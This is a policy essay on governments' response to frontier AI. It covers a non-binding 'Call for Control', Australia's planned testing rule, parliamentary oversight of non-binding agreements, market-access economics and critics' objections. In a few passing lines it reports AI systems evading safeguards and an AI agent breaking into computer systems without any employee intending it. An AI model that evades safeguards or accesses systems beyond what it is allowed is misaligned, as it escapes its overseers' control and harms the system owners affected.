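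The AI incidents of summer 2026 may have increased governments' resolve on frontier models. The leaders who signed the Call in September cited cases of AI systems evading safeguards, and Australia announced its plan for binding duties in November. The timing is consistent with this, but signing a declaration takes little resolve, and Australia has not yet published a bill.

The incidents had no visible effect on existing disputes. The EU had negotiated its postponement before the July attack on Hugging Face, and the postponement went ahead at the end of that month. Trump announced his investigation of the EU also in July. American concern about AI risk has therefore not softened the administration's view of foreign regulators.

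Australia's plan did not keep it out of American partnerships. Five days after the Australian government announced the plan, the State Department listed Australia among the members of the San Francisco Declaration. Officials had presumably finished negotiating the declaration before the announcement, so the listing is only slight evidence that the US government tolerates the plan. The US government will have more reason to react once Australia publishes a bill that specifies a start date and which companies it covers.

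## The political case for and against acting without a major power

Even if a government can defend the testing rule in court and withstand foreign threats, it still has to persuade its legislature that the rule is worth having. Some opponents will object to how leaders made the declarations, or doubt that their signatures prove anything. Others will say that a limit achieves nothing without the United States or China. Some campaigners think the approach is too timid.

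### Declarations without a parliamentary vote

The democratic objection is that leaders can sign a non-binding agreement without consulting the legislature, then use it to put pressure on that legislature. No parliament had to approve the Call for Control before a prime minister signed it, but a minister can later tell members that their country has given its word and that voting against the testing rule would embarrass it abroad.

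The United States often makes non-binding agreements. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway built databases of more than 3,000 that it had made over about three decades for *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023). These agreements are attractive partly because the Senate does not have to approve them. When a congressional committee asked in 2015 why the Iran nuclear deal was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry replied that "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

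A law Congress passed in December 2022 requires the State Department to send Congress the texts of significant non-binding agreements every month, publish most of them, and explain the president's authority to make them. The explanations have become a formality. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the department gave the same explanation every time through July 2026, that the Constitution lets the president represent the nation in foreign affairs. It used this explanation for both a memorandum with Iran and a multilateral understanding on military AI.

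The law also has large gaps. It exempts non-binding agreements made under defence or intelligence powers. The Defense Department alone identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements when Bradley and colleagues sued for its records. The law also does not clearly require officials to write down non-binding oral understandings. Congress may therefore never receive a text of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen about AI in military decisions.

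Legislators elsewhere have similar worries. After a dispute over a UN agreement on migration, a Swiss parliamentary committee warned of a "creeping weakening of Parliament's democratic rights". The Swiss government promised to consult members more often but said it could not involve them in every text. In Finland, which helped launch the Call, the foreign ministry's legal adviser said in 2021 that the government decided case by case whether to inform parliament about important non-binding texts.

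Supporters of the testing rule can reply that a legislature must still pass the limit. This is a good answer if the rule needs a new statute, because members can read, amend or reject the bill, even if they feel embarrassed to vote no. The Call was also public from the first day, so secrecy is not a problem.

The answer is much weaker if ministers already have the power they need. Bradley and colleagues describe how the Obama administration planned to meet its non-binding emissions pledge under the Paris climate agreement by using the Clean Air Act, which Congress had passed decades earlier. Congress could have stopped this only with a new law, which the president could have vetoed. A minister might likewise use a broad old power over unsafe products to impose the testing rule. Parliament can prevent that by requiring its approval before any such regulation takes effect. Congress did something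 similar in 2015, when it suspended the president's power to waive sanctions on Iran while it reviewed the nuclear deal.

Critics can add that twenty governments represent neither the world nor the countries where the leading developers are based. That would matter a great deal if the signatories claimed to legislate for everyone. But Australians most need a say in what companies may sell in Australia, and they elect the parliament that would pass the rule. American developers have no vote there, but neither do the foreign makers of cars and medicines that Australia already regulates. If Australia does nothing, Australians will have no vote on which models they get, because the US government and a few companies will choose what to release.

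### What twenty signatures prove about the risk

A minister may argue that twenty governments would probably not have signed the Call if the danger were imaginary. A sceptic will answer that the governments read the same reports, listened to the same few experts and copied one another. The minister's argument is stronger if the governments judged the danger independently.

Suppose an assessment is 1.5 times as likely to report a serious danger when the danger is real as when it is not. Someone who starts at even odds should move to 3 to 2, a probability of 60%, after one such finding. Each further independent finding multiplies the odds by 1.5, so four findings give odds of about 5 to 1 and twenty give more than 3,000 to 1. But if one government did the assessment and nineteen others relied on it, the odds are still 3 to 2.

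A government's agreement counts as separate evidence if the government examined something the others had not, such as its own tests or an incident at home, and was willing to stay out had the evidence been reassuring. The agreement adds no evidence if the leader would have signed anyway, to please a neighbour or for publicity.

By this standard, the twenty signatures probably represent only a few independent judgements. The leaders cited the same recent incidents and the same warnings from scientists and executives. Many governments also rely on the International AI Safety Report, the work of 100 scientists, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025). Australia may have had more evidence of its own. El Cronista's *UN* reports that experts at a conference during the UN's September meetings cited security breaches that independent researchers had discovered in Australia's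 public health system.

Counting signatures also leaves out some of the best-informed governments. Britain, for example, did not sign the Call, although its AI Security Institute tests frontier models directly. The United States' stated objections are to regulation, so its absence is not evidence that it examined the danger and found it small.

Relying on a good shared source is reasonable. A health minister doesn't need to repeat a drug trial before acting on its results. But the minister who proposes the testing rule should cite the scientists' report and the incidents directly, so legislators can judge how strong that evidence is. She also needs separate evidence that independent tests catch dangerous models, since governments can agree about a danger and still choose a poor remedy.

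### When a developer will accept the test

Critics of the testing rule say it is pointless if other countries build the strongest models. Defenders reply that developers want customers, so a country can set conditions for access to its market. Whether this works depends on a fairly simple calculation. Ignoring other considerations, a developer will submit a model for testing if

**P > C + D**

where P is the profit it would make in that market if it could start selling at once, C is the cost of compliance, and D is the profit it loses through delay.

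Suppose a developer expects to sell a model for 12 months before replacing it, and would earn $12 million from it in a small state over that time. An independent test costs $10 million and delays the launch by three months, which loses another $3 million. The total cost of $13 million is more than the model would earn, so the company doesn't launch it there.

Now suppose twenty states worth $400 million in profit accept one shared test, with $500,000 of paperwork in each. All these figures are illustrative.

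| | Small state alone | Group of twenty | The same small state within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from the market (P) | $12 million | $400 million | $12 million |
| Cost of compliance (C) | $10 million | $20 million | $0.5 million |
| Cost of delay (D) | $3 million | $100 million | $3 million |
| Profit left after both costs | −$1 million | $280 million | $8.5 million |
| Does the developer submit the model? | No | Yes | Yes |

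A small state benefits from a shared test because the developer has already paid for it. If each of the twenty states demanded its own $10 million test, the developer could still pick the richest markets and skip the small one. A common declaration is therefore useful to Kenya or Moldova mainly if it leads states to recognize each other's tests, which the Call does not promise.

Forming a group does not reduce the share of profit lost to delay. With or without a group, a three-month wait costs a quarter of the profit, and a one-year wait would leave nothing to sell. Developers replace frontier models quickly, so a shortage of evaluators could do more harm than a high fee.

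The calculation leaves out factors that could change the result. A developer might refuse a profitable market because it fears that accepting one country's test will encourage others to demand stricter ones. But a company that has already arranged an independent evaluation under the EU's code of practice would pay little extra if Australia accepted the results, so even a fairly small market could be worth entering.

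### AI products that arrived late in the EU

The EU is the best test of this reasoning because it is a large market with strict rules. In June 2026 Apple said it would withhold its new assistant, Siri AI, from iPhones and iPads there (Chen, 2026, *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*). It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires Apple to open its devices to rival services. Apple gave no launch date and said regulators had rejected all its proposals (Stan, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*).

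The European Commission disputed this account. Its spokesperson said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", and that the company had simply asked for an exemption of at least 18 months, according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*. When Siri AI launched in September, British users got it, but iPhone and iPad users in the EU did not (ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*). Apple also held it back in China while dealing with regulators there.

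Apple sells iPhones in the EU without Siri AI, which is evidence against the view that companies will always comply with rules to keep access to a big market. The EU has more than 450 million people, and PhoneArena puts Europe at nearly 27% of Apple's sales. But Apple still has those sales and stands to lose only the profit Siri AI would have added. Complying would also be unusually burdensome, because Apple would have to give competitors lasting access to its devices, whereas a safety test ends. Apple may also hope that disappointed customers will put pressure on the European Commission.

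A company like OpenAI or Anthropic is in a different position because the model is its main product, so withholding it means losing most of the revenue it would have brought in. Italy's experience in 2023 suggests how such a company might respond. The Italian privacy regulator restricted ChatGPT at the end of March, and OpenAI withdrew the service there. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information about their data and more control over it, and adding an age check. Italy, a medium-sized country acting alone, got these changes quickly because they cost OpenAI little.

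AI products more often reach the EU late than not at all. Google opened its Bard chatbot to EU users in July 2023, about four months after releasing it in the United States and Britain, and Meta's AI assistant also arrived late. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reported on research that attributed slower releases to privacy law. The Czech news site iDNES.cz similarly judged that EU rules tend to delay AI features rather than keep them out permanently (*Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá*). It noted that Siri AI would work on Macs in the EU, which makes an eventual release on phones more likely.

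At the September conference that El Cronista covered, supporters of the Californian and European laws argued that companies will adopt the strictest standard everywhere because training a separate model for each jurisdiction is too expensive. Separate training is too expensive, but a company can train one model and still decide country by country where to release it, as Apple did. The strictest standard spreads if a developer changes the model itself to pass a test, but it may not if the test only delays the launch in one market.

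Critics also point out that a testing rule for what Australian companies may sell cannot stop a criminal abroad from using an untested model to attack an Australian hospital. This is a stronger objection than the one about where models are built. The rule could prevent the hospital from buying an AI agent that misbehaves in its own systems, which is a real benefit, but a minister should not promise that it will also prevent attacks from abroad.

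### Nordhaus's climate club

Economists who study agreements that work only if many countries join have focused mainly on climate change. The basic problem is free-riding, in which a country benefits from other countries' efforts without contributing.

In a simple example, ten equal countries can each spend $5 billion on cutting emissions. Each country's cut prevents $20 billion of damage, spread evenly across all ten. A country that acts alone pays $5 billion and gets back $2 billion. If all ten act, each gets back $20 billion, a net gain of $15 billion. But a country that leaves the cuts to the other nine gains $18 billion and pays nothing. Each is therefore tempted to drop out, and the agreement collapses.

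In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the American economist William Nordhaus proposed a solution in which a group of countries cut emissions and impose trade penalties on those that stay out. Using a model, he found that without penalties only coalitions making minimal cuts were stable, while small penalties could sustain a large coalition making deep cuts. In the example above, any penalty that costs an outsider more than $3 billion makes joining the better choice.

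The AI declarations contain no penalties, so Nordhaus's reasoning suggests they would attract many signatures but lead to little costly action. This fairly describes the summits so far. But AI differs from climate in one way that helps the signatories and several that hurt them.

A country keeps more of the benefit from its own AI testing rule than from its own emissions cuts. Cutting Norway's emissions protects everyone about equally, whereas testing an AI agent used in a Norwegian hospital mainly protects Norwegians. If a country kept $6 billion of the $20 billion benefit in the example, it would profit from acting alone. Governments therefore have some reason to adopt a testing rule even if nobody else does.

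Penalties are harder to use. A climate club can put a small tariff on steel and still buy it, whereas a club that keeps out an untested frontier model deprives its own businesses of a tool that may have no close substitute. The largest outsider can also retaliate, and the United States obtained an exemption from the global minimum tax largely by threatening to retaliate. A lawful testing rule is not really a penalty for staying out, because it treats an American model the same whether or not the United States has signed the Call.

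The harm from AI may not shrink in proportion to an agreement's membership. Warming slows if half the world cuts its emissions, but if only half the world tests its AI models, a single dangerous model from the other half could still cause a disaster everywhere. A coalition without the United States or China may therefore achieve very little against the worst risks, although it can still reduce ordinary failures in its members' own markets.

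Open-weight models weaken the club further. Customs officers cannot collect a tariff on a file that anyone can download the way they can on a shipment of steel. A developer that gives a model away also earns no direct profit from Australian users, so it loses little if it is shut out of the market, and by the inequality Australia has almost no leverage over it.

Australia could still regulate the companies that host an open-weight model or build products on it. A rule that banks and hospitals may use only tested models would cover much of the commercial use, though hobbyists and criminals could ignore it. But someone would have to pay for the testing, and a developer with no customers in Australia has no reason to.

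### American sovereignty and competition

The US government objects that a country's AI rules should come from leaders its own citizens elect. President Trump repeated his opposition at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, rejecting any "globalist scheme" of regulation, according to El Cronista. The administration also argues that rules would hold back a technology that Vice-President Vance said has "countless revolutionary applications" in fields including jobs, national security and health care, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*.

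The argument about competition is the more serious of the two. If American developers slow down to satisfy twenty foreign regulators while a rival power's developers do not, the rival may gain a lead. Americans who distrust China can reasonably think that lead would make AI more dangerous. They can also argue that tests harm people by delaying useful products, including tools that defend computer networks.

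Signatories can answer the first objection by accepting its principle and applying it to themselves. If Americans may decide what companies sell in the United States, Australians may do the same in Australia. The testing rule creates no world regulator and gives no foreign official power over an American laboratory. This answer is much weaker for the Call's third request, which concerns a possible international institution, so a minister who relies on sovereignty should defend the national rule separately from that proposal.

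Signatories can answer concerns about competition with China by pointing out that Chinese models would have to pass the same test. An American developer could still train its next model, sell the current one at home and supply its own government while it waited. Some of its revenue from the countries that adopted the rule would be delayed, but this is unlikely to decide a race between the much larger American and Chinese economies. The answer becomes weaker as more countries join, because the delays affect a larger share of a developer's income. It also fails for open-weight models if Chinese developers give their models away while American companies sell theirs, since the test would then mainly restrict the American companies.

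Waiting for evaluations harms users by delaying their access to new models, even when the delay is justified on safety grounds. The signatories could reduce this harm by setting a deadline for each evaluation and allowing a model to be sold provisionally if the evaluator misses the deadline. Critics worried about safety would object to that provision because a slow evaluator could let a dangerous model reach the market.

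### Critics who want stronger limits

CeSIA, the French safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared risk limits. According to Libnanews, the Élysée's announcement included no timetable for carrying out the commitments and no sanctions for ignoring them.

Without a shared limit, independent testing can produce a result that nobody knows how to use. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model helps an amateur complete a third of the steps in a serious cyberattack. France might consider that acceptable and Canada might not, and both could say they had honoured the Paris Call. The developer would face two standards, which would raise its compliance costs and make it more likely to skip the smaller market.

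Governments could have set the thresholds planned at Seoul when they met in Paris in February 2025, but the summit produced none, and Anthropic called it a "missed opportunity", TVC News reports. RUSI adds that the summit's programme included no follow-up on the promises companies made at Seoul.

Defenders of the Paris Call can reply that a text with firm limits would have attracted fewer signatures, and perhaps none from the large developers. They are probably right, but a company that signs only vague promises has agreed to very little, so CeSIA's complaint still stands. It gives a legislator a reason to put a limit in her own statute and then persuade other countries to match it.

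AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects to negotiating first. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that politicians are losing control of the companies that make AI, not of the technology. He argued that a global agreement would take years, while the companies carried on as before. He said the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing existing European law and laws against computer attacks, and by holding developers liable. According to cash.ch, he said the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

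Spielkamp's criticism is persuasive when applied to the EU, which already has an AI Act with large fines and a Commission that can enforce it. Eight EU leaders signed the Call, and voters could fairly ask what they have done to press the Commission to use that power. The criticism is less persuasive when applied to Kenya or Australia, which have no comparable law to enforce.

Existing criminal law is also poorly suited to some of the incidents that alarmed the signatories. Laws against hacking usually require prosecutors to prove that someone intended to gain unauthorised access, or at least knew about it. If an AI agent breaks into a computer system without any employee wanting it to, prosecutors may have nobody to convict. Civil liability is more promising, but Spielkamp's threat of heavy penalties would deter a company only if it could foresee what its model might do, and testing the model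 before sale would help it do so.

Governments could enforce existing laws while they negotiate new ones, because diplomats and regulators are mostly different people. Spielkamp's criticism is hardest to answer when a government cites the talks as a reason to delay enforcement. An opposition member who suspects this could ask the minister which existing powers the government has used against a frontier developer since it signed the Call.
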